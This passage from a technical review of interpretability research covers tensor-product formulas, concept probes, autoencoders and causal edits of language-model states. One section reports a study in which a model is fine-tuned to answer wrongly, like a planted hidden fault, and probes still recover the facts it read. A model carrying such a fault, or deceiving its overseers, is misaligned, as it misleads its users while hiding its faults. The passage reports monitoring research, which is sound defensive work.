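| Syllogisms | choose the conclusion that follows from two premises | 1,956 | 1,772 |
| Code execution | give the output of a short Python function | 1,329 | 3,771 |
| Passive | turn "the spy helped the poet" into the passive | 993 | 1,130 |
| Tense | change a sentence from past to present | 993 | 1,130 |
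| Questions | turn a statement into a yes/no question | 1,038 | 1,283 |

The role counts are large because the best scheme assumes that each token's state also stores the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the state at "helped" stores "The", "spy" and "helped", and the role of "spy" there is "subject noun, as stored at the verb". A simpler version, in which each state stores only its own token, fit less well.

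The model was almost as accurate with formulas that used task-specific roles as with its own states. The largest average gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Having more roles cannot fully explain the task-specific scheme's advantage, since it also did best on syllogisms, where it has fewer roles than the bidirectional scheme. In later experiments, McCoy and colleagues also used the formulas to edit parts of the states, and the model's answers usually changed as intended.

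This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the model has to work from the formula's vectors. But the researchers compare only the rates of correct answers. GPT-OSS-20b gets 76% of the syllogisms right. A substitute that also got 76% right could make its mistakes on different syllogisms, and the two could then disagree on as many as 48% of the full set. An auditor who wants to predict a model's errors would need to know how often the original and the substitute give the same answer to the same question.

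The formula also describes only how the model stores the question. Its fillers are the words, digits and symbols of the prompt, which an auditor can already read. In the arithmetic example, each term depends on one symbol and its role, so no term represents the product of −6 and 3. The model presumably does the multiplication at the positions where it writes its answer, which the experiment does not alter. Such a formula would also have no term for a conclusion the model has drawn or an intention to deceive the user, unless a researcher found a way to add one.

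Extending the method to everyday prompts would take a lot of computing time. Analyzing this one model on six tasks took a little over 3,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The human work may be a bigger obstacle. The researchers wrote a separate procedure for assigning roles in each domain, which they could do because every prompt followed a known pattern. Nobody can write down the roles for an open-ended conversation in advance. In 2020, Soulos and colleagues had DISCOVER learn its own roles, but they applied it to recurrent networks on a simple artificial task.

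### Word-position pairs the formula has never seen

A substitution can succeed even if the network does not bind fillers to roles. If every filler and every role has its own perpendicular direction, each pair gets its own cell in the grid. W can then assign an unrelated vector to each cell, which makes the formula a lookup table for pairs such as "lion in first place". The list experiments had enough room for this, since filler vectors had 300 entries for 300 nouns and role vectors had 100 entries for 12 roles.

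McCoy and colleagues demonstrated the problem using two encoders whose structure they knew. One used a tensor product of random vectors, and the other used a separate random vector for every letter-position pair. The formula fitted both, but when the researchers left some pairs out of the fitting data, it could predict those pairs only for the tensor product encoder. Success on unseen pairs is therefore the main evidence for binding.

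They then ran the same test on the trained networks. For the letter networks, they fitted the formula to lists that never had A in first place, C in third or D in fourth, among other restrictions, and tested it on lists such as A M C D Q W. (The networks themselves had trained on all these pairs.) A lookup table could place M, Q and W correctly. At best, it would also know that A, C and D belong in the three remaining places, which leaves 3! = 6 possible orders and a one-in-six chance of guessing the right one. With n unseen pairs, the chance is 1/n!:

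| Unseen pairs | Best accuracy without systematic binding |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.8% |

Nearly all the networks did far better than this when several pairs were unseen, including all seven language models at their middle layers. The exceptions were one of the letter networks, the first layer of some language models, and GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic. In preliminary arithmetic tests with two unseen pairs, the formula reached 43%, below the 50% baseline. The tasks with the strongest substitution results therefore do not always provide the strongest evidence for binding.

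To make the formula generalize, the researchers had to penalize it for using many dimensions. In preliminary tests on three language models, accuracy with five unseen pairs was 0% without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. They chose the strength of the penalty on one set of unseen pairs and measured accuracy on another. The results show that two formulas can both fit the recorded states well even when only one of them captures how those states depend on shared parts.

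McCoy and colleagues used fixed sentence templates to test language models on unseen pairs of words and roles. A fixed structure is needed to keep a pair such as "doctor as subject" out of the data under every plausible definition of its role, but distinguishing grammatical roles from positional ones requires varied structures. The tests therefore leave open whether the roles are grammatical.

Binding in the states also does not guarantee that a network will handle new combinations well. McCoy and colleagues cite networks that were trained with "hedgehog" only as a subject and often made errors when it appeared as an object. They suggest that a network may develop systematic states only for combinations in its training data. A neat formula for familiar inputs could then describe the network poorly on the unusual inputs that auditors worry about most.

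### Probes and autoencoders from one formula

If the formula describes a network's states, it should also explain why other interpretability tools work. Zhang and McCoy test this by calculating linear probes, sparse autoencoders and vector analogies directly from a fitted formula, then comparing them with the standard versions.

For language, they used 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the states that the formula explains on new sentences:

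| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | language | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | language | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | language | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models fit less well because they were not trained to represent a sentence in their state at the full stop. But only the subject, verb and object vary in this template, so together they fully determine that state. The formula can assign any vector to each word in each role. Apart from imperfect fitting and rounding, the missing 26% to 36% must therefore depend on combinations of words, such as which actor sees which chef. The formula cannot express this because it only adds a separate term for each word.

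How much this matters for behaviour is unclear. One recurrent network that reversed lists made no errors when the formula's vectors replaced its own, even though R² was only 0.83. Much of the variation in a state may be irrelevant to the network's task, although it could matter for another one.

A probe can be derived in three steps. The first subtracts b from a state h and approximately reverses W to recover the grid. The second unbinds the role of interest with its unbinding vector u. The third takes the dot product of the result with every filler vector and picks the highest score. As in the Waterloo hybrid, these steps combine into a single linear probe, which here needs no separate training.

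For example, suppose the sentence is "cats chase dogs", W only lays the grid out as a list, and b is zero. The state is then (3, 3, 2, 3, −1, 1), and the subject's unbinding vector, u = (1, 0, −1), recovers (1, 2) from it. The dot product of (1, 2) with "cats" is 5, with "dogs" 4 and with "chase" 1, so the probe picks "cats". The dot product of the state with the grid cats ⊗ u, written out as (1, 0, −1, 2, 0, −2), gives the same 5 in a single step. That list of six numbers can also serve as the detector for "cats-as-subject" in a sparse autoencoder, which takes the dot product and sets negative results to zero.

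The calculated probes usually came close to the trained ones. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Network and concept | Trained probe | Calculated probe |
|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma, subject | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, subject | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| ModernBERT, subject | 99.3 | 89.6 |
| List-reversing GRU, first item | 58.7 | 57.3 |
| List-reversing LSTM, first item | 65.9 | 75.6 |

The LSTM is another recurrent design. In the last two rows, both kinds of probe do badly on the same items, as one would expect if the formula describes how the network stores them. The calculated probe does better than the trained one in the last row, so the trained probe was not the best linear probe.

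The weak point of the derivation is reversing W. In the recurrent networks, W usually compresses a grid of 4,096 numbers into a state of 256 numbers, so no exact inverse exists. Zhang and McCoy use an approximate inverse, tune it on states whose fillers they already know, and say they have no principled explanation of why it works. In one exploratory fit, where W should have been invertible, the inverse recovered the grid from the formula's own output but failed on the network's real states.

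Zhang and McCoy built sparse autoencoders with one feature for each of the 159 word-role pairs. A feature's quality is the chance that it responds more strongly to a sentence that contains its pair than to one that does not. Average quality was between 95% and almost 100%, compared with 73% to 98% for standard autoencoders, which learn their features without labels. The calculated autoencoders also reconstructed the states well, with an average R² of 0.96, but this doesn't add evidence that the formula fits. For GPT-OSS-20b, the autoencoder reached 0.98 and the formula only 0.74, because the autoencoder receives the state itself and the formula only the three words.

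Analogies also held in ModernBERT's sentence vectors. Swapping one occupation for another changed the vector in a similar direction regardless of the other words in the sentence, with an average cosine of 0.89 between the changes. The formula's predicted changes had a cosine of 0.94 with the actual changes.

These results show that the formula is compatible with several tools, but probes and autoencoders would also succeed under a simpler theory, in which a state is a sum of unrelated vectors for "cats-as-subject", "dogs-as-object" and so on. The success of the calculated probes for subject and object is evidence for binding, because they use the same filler vectors and would fail if the two roles stored words in unrelated ways. When Zhang and McCoy left some noun-role pairs out of the fit, the average R² for the embedding models fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. They do not report this test for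 the language models.

### Codes that are not single directions

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained GRUs to memorize and repeat a sequence, and found that no set of separate directions could describe the states of the smallest networks. These networks, with states of 48 or 64 numbers, distinguished positions by the size of a token's vector instead of its direction. The researchers call this an onion code, because each position occupies a different layer and any direction cuts through several layers. Larger networks learned to use separate linear subspaces for different positions, although their states were also compatible with an onion code.

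Ordinary decimal notation works in a similar way. The number 72 is 7 × 10 + 2 × 1, a sum of fillers (7 and 2) multiplied by roles (10 and 1). These roles differ only in size. No linear function of the number gives its last digit, because it returns to 0 every time the number reaches a multiple of ten. One can still recover both digits by finding the 7 and subtracting 70, which leaves 2.

This explains how a tensor product formula can fit an onion code even though linear unbinding fails. The sum still describes the code, but the role vectors are not linearly independent. Zhang and McCoy answer the objection along these lines, noting that linear probes could not fully recover the contents of their GRUs and LSTMs, yet the networks worked almost perfectly with the formula's vectors in place of their own.

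The reply defends the formula but leaves a problem for interpretability, because a network can have a simple symbolic description even when the linear probes that most researchers use fail on it. Csordás and colleagues point out that experiments that intervene on a network's states also typically look only for linear structure. A researcher who finds nothing with these methods cannot conclude that the concept is absent.

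Filler vectors can represent circular features because they can have many dimensions, so the vectors for the seven weekdays can lie on a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for modular addition, such as working out which day comes four days after Friday.

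The formula can therefore fit the circle, but it doesn't explain it. It gives each weekday its own vector and would fit just as well if the days were arranged randomly, even though the addition works because they are in circular order. Engels and colleagues also found that the models' circles represent time as continuous. DISCOVER has so far used only fixed lists of separate fillers, so it has no vector for a time between two days, though McCoy and colleagues note that tensor products can in principle use continuous fillers.

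Even for weekdays, a state that falls between two points on the circle may not represent a time between two days, because the surrounding text could have moved it there. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests this on 32,799 passages that end in a weekday, after using 16,879 others to locate the part of the state that represents the day. It replaces the last word of each passage with each of the seven weekdays and records the model's state every time, so that only the day changes. If the surrounding text shifts all seven points together, the effects of day and context add up, as the tensor product formula requires. If it moves the points around the circle, the formula would need different weekday vectors in different contexts.

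### How a transformer might compute such states

A tensor product formula can match a network's states even if the network never computes a tensor product. Two papers look for the mechanism that produces such states in the transformer's own operations, one mainly by examining weights and the other by argument alone.

*GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the word vectors and weight-matrix vectors in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a 2019 model, are nearly perpendicular to one another. A vector-symbolic architecture would need this property, but random vectors with as many dimensions also have it.

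Knittel and colleagues also looked at individual neurons. A neuron in a layer's feedforward network takes the dot product of the state with a list of weights, so its weights form a vector that one can compare with word vectors. For each neuron in the first layer, they added up word vectors similar to its weights, keeping those that improved the match. For more than 80% of the neurons, the sum had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the weights.

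This evidence is weaker than it seems. GPT-2 small has states of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If its word vectors were random, the sum of the 20 that best match any given direction would still have a cosine of about 0.5 with it. Knittel and colleagues report no comparison with random weights. The word lists are more convincing, because chance matches would not share a meaning. One neuron's list consists mainly of first names, such as "Chris", "Kevin" and "Jeff", and another's contains "being", "be" and "beings". Another list, which includes "CNN", "Cold", "NBC" and "lying", is harder to explain.

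In one case the researchers also tested a neuron's effect by setting it to zero. This made "to" less likely after "In relation" but not after "I was listening", which was consistent with the neuron's weights. The rest of their account is interpretation, including the idea that attention unbinds, bundles and rebinds concepts. They call their findings preliminary.

A transformer uses attention to move information between positions. Each position produces a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The model takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of the positions available to it, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the values. In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) interprets this as a soft form of unbinding, in which keys are roles, values are fillers and the query specifies a particular role.

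The comparison has a sound mathematical basis. If one binds two values to their keys and unbinds the sum with a query q, the result is

(v₁ ⊗ k₁ + v₂ ⊗ k₂)q = (k₁ · q)v₁ + (k₂ · q)v₂

This is attention without the step that turns dot products into weights. That step sharpens the selection when the keys are easy to tell apart. Suppose "cats" is stored under the key for subject and "dogs" under the key for object. If the query's scaled dot products with the two keys are 4 and 0, the result is 98% "cats". If the dot products are 1 and 0, the result is 73% "cats" and 27% "dogs". Dhayalkar argues that such blends could explain why language models sometimes mix up variables.

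Unlike a vector-symbolic architecture, attention keeps each key and value at its own position, so a model can look up the subject without storing subject and object in one vector. Attention could therefore work exactly as Dhayalkar describes even if no individual state in the model contains a binding. Dhayalkar acknowledges other gaps in the analogy, such as attention heads that do several jobs or spread their weights over many positions. Dhayalkar also proposes ways to measure how closely a head resembles an unbinding operation, including testing how well a filler can still be recovered as more pairs are added, but reports no measurements.

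## Decoding concepts from a model's internal states

McCoy and colleagues' formula predicts the model's state from the words of a prompt. Decoding does the reverse and infers concepts from the state, which an auditor needs to do when the concept of interest does not appear in the prompt. But a decoder is usually a trained model too, and it can learn to supply answers that the state does not contain.

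### Directions fitted from examples

The best-known early method comes from image recognition. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) represents a concept by a *concept activation vector* (CAV). To get a CAV for "striped", a researcher collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then records the network's states for all of them at one layer. A linear classifier learns a flat boundary between the two sets of states. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

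So far, the method is an ordinary linear probe. The second part, *testing with CAVs* (TCAV), measures whether a small step in the striped direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". It takes the dot product of the CAV with the gradient, a list of how fast the score changes with each entry of the state. If the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the step raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the dot product is positive. A TCAV score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect. Because only the sign counts, a tiny effect on every photograph gives the same TCAV score as a large one.

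Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically with 500 different sets of random pictures, and keep a concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. This test guards against chance but not against misleading examples. When they used a CAV for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were all pinstripes, presumably because the people in the example pictures wore suits. A CAV like that could pass the test even if it measured clothing rather than the intended concept.

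TCAV also uses the direction that detects a concept as if it were the direction that adds it. In the earlier example with "cat" at (1, 0) and "happy" at (1, 1), the probe (1, −1) equals twice "cat" minus "happy". Moving along the probe adds "cat" and removes "happy", and TCAV would attribute the combined effect to "cat".

The choice of random examples also matters. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The TCAV score can still be unstable, because it jumps whenever a dot product changes sign. Suppose 40 of 100 zebra photographs have a clearly positive dot product, 10 have a clearly negative one, and 50 are at zero. Slight differences between CAVs can push those 50 to either side, so the score could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. Averaging over several runs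 reduces this variation. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and Tiomoko, 2026) instead replaces the jump with a smooth function, and its results challenge the usual practice of dividing the random examples among many CAVs.

Concept activation vectors (CAVs) from different layers of a network can disagree, and more random examples cannot resolve the disagreement. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) scores how consistently a concept appears to favour or oppose a class across layers. In a standard image classifier, the average consistency was 0.87 over 96 combinations of concept and class, but 13 scored below 0.5. For those 13, an auditor's conclusion could depend on which layer they examined. Wenkmann and Garreau cite evidence that two datasets can give quite different CAVs for the same concept, and that a CAV can depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

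### From "Mexico" to "peso"

A single direction cannot show how concepts in a language model's state relate to one another. Bronzini and colleagues try to recover these relations by translating the state into a VSA vector, for which they have a codebook. Their Hyperdimensional Probe works as follows:

1. The language model reads an unfinished analogy, "Denmark : krone = Mexico :". The researchers record its states at the final colon in the second half of its layers. For the model OLMo-2, this gives 33 vectors of 5,120 numbers.
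2. A clustering algorithm sorts these vectors into five groups, and the researchers add up the five group averages. The result is one vector of 5,120 numbers.
3. A small neural network, the encoder, turns this into a VSA vector of 4,096 numbers between −1 and 1.
4. The researchers unbind "Mexico" by multiplying the VSA vector by the codebook entry for "Mexico", then compare the result with all 2,996 entries. If "peso" is the closest and its cosine is above 0.1, well above chance, the probe reports the pair "Mexico" and "peso".

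In practice, the last step also tries the other words in the prompt and some combinations of them. Pooling the layers spares the researchers from choosing one, but it also prevents the probe from showing where in the model a concept appears.

The encoder has 55 to 71 million parameters and learns from 395,944 analogies about capitals, currencies, plurals, verb forms, arithmetic and other subjects. Its target for each is the vector of the complete analogy:

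sign(Denmark * krone + Mexico * peso)

The prompt does not contain "peso", so the encoder must get it either from the model's state or from its own memory. The target also supplies the binding, so an encoder of this size could learn to produce Mexico * peso from a state that stores the two words in some other way. A successful reading therefore does not show that the language model binds them.

On analogies held back from training, the encoder did best on Llama 3.1 8B, where its output had a cosine of 0.89 with the target and 94% of its signs were correct. This is much better than the baseline, but the baseline cosine is 0.5 rather than zero. Adding two vectors of +1s and −1s cancels about half the entries to zero. If the software turns those zeros into −1, three quarters of the target's entries are −1, and an encoder that always output −1 would have a cosine of 0.5 and get 75% of the signs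 right. Bronzini and colleagues report exactly these figures for an encoder that received shuffled states, and its outputs were nearly all close to −1.

### The model's answer or the probe's memory

For the main test, Bronzini and colleagues reworded all 114,099 analogies in the form "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". The table shows the percentage of analogies for which each method gave the missing word. The middle column shows results for *direct logit attribution*, which multiplies a model's intermediate states by its own output matrix to find which words those states make more likely.

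| Model | Model's own first choice | Direct logit attribution | Hyperdimensional Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1 | 77.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 26.7 | 30.0 | 69.2 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 36.9 | 41.3 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 46.7 | 89.1 |
| Phi-4 | 51.9 | 58.5 | 88.7 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 52.9 | 71.4 | 87.9 |
| Average | 35.2 | 54.2 | 83.2 |

The probe found the right word in 83% of cases, while the models gave it in only 35%. Either the models often represent an answer they do not give, or the probe has learned which words go together.

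For Llama 4, the first explanation is plausible. Its top prediction was a blank space in 76% of cases, and the right word was often among its next few predictions. Direct logit attribution, which needs no training on the analogies, found the word in 77% of cases. The model apparently represented the answer, but the prompt's format kept it from being the top prediction. For GPT-2, direct logit attribution found the word in only 30% of cases, while the probe found it in 69%. The probe may be better at detecting weakly represented answers, but it may also be supplying answers that GPT-2 does not represent.

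The second possibility is hard to exclude because the test's reworded sentences contain the same word pairs as the training sentences. An encoder could detect "Mexico" in the state, infer from "Denmark" and "krone" that the subject is currencies, and produce "peso" from memory. Bronzini and colleagues found traces of such memorization. In about 2% of cases, the probe returned a word it had learned to associate with one of the prompt's words in a different kind of analogy, as if it had answered "English" when the analogy called for Australia's capital. But when the memorized word is also the right answer, the case counts as a success, so the 2% does not measure how common memorization is.

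Bronzini and colleagues ran two control tests. The probe found the right word in 8% of cases when they shuffled the states, and in 10% when they unbound concepts unrelated to the prompt. These results show that the probe depends on the state and the query, but not that the state contains "peso", because shuffling also destroys any trace of "Mexico". A probe that had memorized every pair would also fail both tests.

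John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a more informative test in 2019, the *control task*. The researcher assigns labels at random, so that the language model cannot have learned them, and trains a probe of the same design to predict them. This control probe's accuracy shows how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as the original probe's accuracy minus the control probe's accuracy. A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity provides little evidence about the language model.

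For the analogies, a researcher could pair each country with a random currency, such as Mexico with the rupee, and train a new encoder on the false pairs. If the new encoder returned "rupee" for Mexico in reworded sentences almost as often as the original returns "peso", the 83% would mostly reflect pairs the encoder had memorized. The researcher could also train an encoder on pairs that include "Mexico" or "peso" but never both, then test it on the two together, as McCoy and colleagues did with word-role pairs. Bronzini and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang as the source of their two controls, but neither control uses random labels or unseen pairs.

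A third approach is to study text whose hidden causes are known exactly. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) does this with texts about navigating a grid world. Because Jin and Rinard have an exact causal model of the texts, they can state which hidden variables a language model would have to represent and draw stronger conclusions when a probe finds them.

The Hyperdimensional Probe's failures are also ambiguous. It found no concepts in 88% of the mathematical analogies for Llama 4 and 91% for OLMo-2, compared with about 1% to 2% of the grammatical ones. Bronzini and colleagues suggest that the models' states are blank because these analogies require abstract reasoning and rarely occur in training text. But mathematical analogies make up 6% of the test sentences and only 1.7% of the encoder's training examples, so the encoder may have seen too few examples of each number to recognize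 it even when the state contains it.

In a second experiment, the probe read a model's states while the model answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The target this time was a plain sum of the concepts in the question and the answer. The cosine similarity between the encoder's output and the target was 0.53 for a Llama model, compared with 0.24 for shuffled states. It was 0.52 for GPT-2, even though only 21% of GPT-2's outputs contained the right answer. The encoder did about equally well on a model that mostly failed the task, so it was probably picking up the words of the question more than the model's understanding of them.

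When asked "What do laboratories try to produce hydrogen from?", the Llama model answered "water and heat" instead of "solar energy and water". The probe detected "try", "produce", "hydrogen", "solar" and "water" before the model answered, but no longer detected "hydrogen" afterwards. Bronzini and colleagues suggest that the model makes mistakes when its internal states stop representing concepts from the question. The evidence for this is thin, since the correlation between answer quality and the share of question concepts that remained was only 0.2, and GPT-2's errors showed no such pattern.

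An intervention could test these interpretations, but the encoder cannot translate VSA vectors back into model states. The researchers therefore cannot replace "peso" with "krone" and see whether the model's answer changes. They acknowledge that this rules out causal validation and that they could not measure how well they had limited the probe's own learning. They have built a preliminary version with a decoder, but have so far used it only to change the language in which a model writes.

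### Reading who lives where

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, also decode pairs of concepts, but derive the links between the concepts from the model's own behaviour. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", a *propositional probe* should return LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru). Pairing each of 60 names with 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations gives 4,260 possible facts. The researchers decode the words and the links separately instead of training a probe for each fact.

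To decode the words, the probe uses one vector for each of the 131 names and attributes. The vector for "Peru" is the average state at the relevant token in sentences that mention Peru, minus the average of all the country vectors. At each token of a new passage, the probe picks the country whose vector has the highest dot product with the state, or none if every dot product is below a threshold.

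The method for the links relies on an earlier finding by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt that a word's state is approximately a sum of two parts:

state at "Alice" ≈ Alice + first name tag

state at "Laos" ≈ Laos + first country tag

"Bob" and "Peru" have a second pair of matching tags. Tagging solves the binding problem without multiplying vectors, because each word keeps its own position and the tags show which words belong together.

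To find the part of the state that holds the tags, Feng and colleagues first erase them. They move the states of the two names to the midpoint between their tags, and do the same for the countries. The model can then only guess who lives where, and it gives the right country a probability of about one half. Next, they add a small vector x to Alice's state and subtract it from Bob's, and do the same with a vector y for Laos and Peru. If x and y match as tags, the model recovers the right answer. For small changes, the probability is roughly

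F(x, y) ≈ ½ + xᵀHy

where the matrix H records how strongly each pair of directions restores the link. The 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, are enough to capture the tags.

The probe then compares words within this smaller space. Suppose it had only two dimensions, with Alice at (2, −1), Bob at (−1, 2) and Laos at (1.5, −1). The dot product of Laos with Alice is 4 and with Bob −3.5, so the probe assigns Laos to Alice. (The actual measure also gives more weight to the stronger directions.)

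Unlike the Hyperdimensional Probe, this method includes a causal test. In passages about three people, Feng and colleagues swapped the 50-dimensional parts of the model's states for two of them, then asked the model where each person lived. Its answers for those two people switched, while swapping random parts of the same size had no such effect. The model therefore uses what the probe reads to link names with countries, at least in simple sentences like these.

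### Right facts behind wrong answers

Feng and colleagues built the probes from sentences that follow a fixed template. They then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same kinds of fact, and on Spanish translations of those stories. Each passage contains six facts about two people. The language model was Tulu-2-13B, a 2023 version of Llama 2. The comparison method asks the model directly about each fact.

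The table shows the percentage of passages with all six facts decoded correctly, and the overlap between the decoded facts and the true ones. Overlap is the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either, so five correct facts and one wrong one give 5/7, or 0.71.

| Passages | All right, asking | All right, probe | Overlap, asking | Overlap, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100 | 97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
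| Stories | 93 | 55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40 | 26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 7 | 98 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 4 | 55 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 6 | 24 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 0 | 9 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The first three rows show how well the probes transfer to less uniform text. On stories, their overlap of 0.90 is close to the 0.98 from asking the model, but they get at least one fact wrong in 45% of cases. Most of these failures seem to come from misidentifying individual words. The name, food, country and occupation probes were right in 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of stories, so if their errors were independent, all four would be right in only 68%. Feng and colleagues also set the detection thresholds using other stories and translations,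 according to one of the paper's appendices, so the transfer is not completely blind.

The links depend on the 50 directions that the researchers found. When they used 50 random directions instead, the overlap on templates fell to 0.33. This is the expected overlap for a probe that reads every word correctly but guesses the links, since three right facts and three wrong ones give 3/9.

In the next three rows, the passage begins with "Always answer the opposite." The model's answers become mostly wrong, but the decoded facts hardly change. This suggests that the model still reads the passage correctly and goes wrong when it answers. An engineer would want to know whether a model misread the passage or answered wrongly after reading it correctly, because the two errors need different fixes. This case is fairly easy, though, because a model has to register the right answer before it can give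 the opposite.

The last row shows a harder test, in which Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish passages incorrectly, as an attacker might do to plant a hidden fault. The probe still recovered most of the facts, with an overlap of 0.68, but the share of passages for which it got all six facts right fell from 26% to 9%. The fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents the passage, or it may have changed the states so that the probe decodes them wrongly even though they still represent the passage correctly for the model.

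A third experiment tested gender stereotypes. The model read a passage stating, for example, that a nurse is male and a chief executive is female, and then had to give the gender of one of them. The probe was less biased than the model's answers, but it was still more accurate when the passage fitted the stereotype. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects how the model links the words as well as how it answers. The decoded facts therefore do not always match the passage. An auditor would want them to reflect how the model represents the passage, including its errors, but this experiment cannot show whether the bias comes from the model or the probe.

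All the facts in these experiments appear in the passage, so an auditor could get them by reading it. The probe adds evidence about whether the model encoded them. Decoding a conclusion the model reached by itself would be more useful but harder to check, because the researcher would have no text to compare it with.

### Changes that break a probe

When a passage described three people, Feng and colleagues' measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third, even though exchanging their tags still worked. The researchers suspect that some of their 50 directions are unrelated to links, or that the directions miss part of the tags. The measure also depended somewhat on the order in which the passage mentioned names and attributes.

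Passing a causal test in one setting does not guarantee transfer to another either, as one of Feng and colleagues' comparisons shows. A standard method, *distributed alignment search*, uses training examples to find directions that make an exchange succeed. Its directions worked for exchanging the first and second person but not the second and third. When they were used in the propositional probe, the overlap was only 0.35 even on templates, barely better than guessing the links.

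Changes in phrasing can also cause failures, as they did for Dhanraj and Eliasmith's linear encoder. None of these supervised probes can extract concepts that were absent from their training. Bronzini and colleagues say this is true of theirs however large the codebook is.

Decoding faces another difficulty when facts change partway through a text. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) probed the language models BART and T5 for the changing contents of beakers, decoding each beaker's contents from the internal states at the words that first described it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts in which objects move between boxes. Its probes of Llama 3.1 70B could not consistently recover the contents of all the boxes from the internal state at the final token.

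The model may still be able to track the boxes, because attention can retrieve information from earlier tokens when a question requires it. A probe that reads only the final token, as the Hyperdimensional Probe does, can therefore miss information available to the model elsewhere.

The 2026 paper also warns that its accuracy measure can make a probe look better than it is. Each text has seven boxes. If every object is in exactly one of them, a probe that answers "not present" for every object and box is right six times out of seven (86%) without reading anything from the state.

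## Editing concepts inside a model and observing its behaviour

A probe can detect a concept that has no effect on what the model does. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a language model in which a linear decoder could read moral framing from the model's states, although that framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. Editing the state can reveal this, because an edit changes the output only if later computation responds to it.

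### Edits that work by an unusual route

A successful edit does not show whether the model normally computes its answer that way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an edit can work through a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Suppose a model's internal state has three numbers, and a feature is either +1 or −1. The first number holds the feature and affects the output. The second also holds the feature but has no effect on later layers. The third is always 0 in normal use, but changing it would affect later layers. The output is the first number plus twice the third.

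| | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Feature is −1 | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 |
| Feature is +1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| First state, edited along (0, 1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

The edit gives the first state the same dot product with (0, 1, 1) as the second state has, and the output flips as if the feature had changed. But the number the model normally uses is still −1, and the edit worked only because it made the third number nonzero. Replacing the whole state would avoid this problem by keeping the third number at 0, but it would also change everything else in the state.

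Makelov and colleagues ask for extra evidence that the edited direction is the one the model uses, but they do not conclude that researchers should give up on such edits. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, they consider edits to the residual stream less prone to the illusion. Other researchers dispute how often the illusion arises in practice.

The edited state, (−1, 0, 1), never occurs in normal use, which may be a warning sign. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three popular methods produce such unusual states, even when the model's behaviour changes as intended. An unusual state can be harmless if later layers ignore whatever is unusual about it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which edits succeed for the right reason, so a method for telling harmless cases from harmful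 ones can't be checked against known answers.

The risk is presumably greater when researchers train an edit to produce the output they want, because training can result in any edit that produces that output. McCoy and colleagues avoid this by fitting their formula only to the model's states and then calculating the edits from it.

### Moving "clever" from the object to the subject

In the formula, a state is a sum of bound pairs, so one can change the sentence it represents by subtracting one pair and adding another. Take "The spy helped the clever poet". To move "clever" to the subject, the edit is

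h′ = h − W(clever ⊗ object adjective) + W(clever ⊗ subject adjective)

The model should then behave as if its input had been "The clever spy helped the poet". If its task is to make the sentence passive, its output should change from "The clever poet was helped by the spy" to "The poet was helped by the clever spy".

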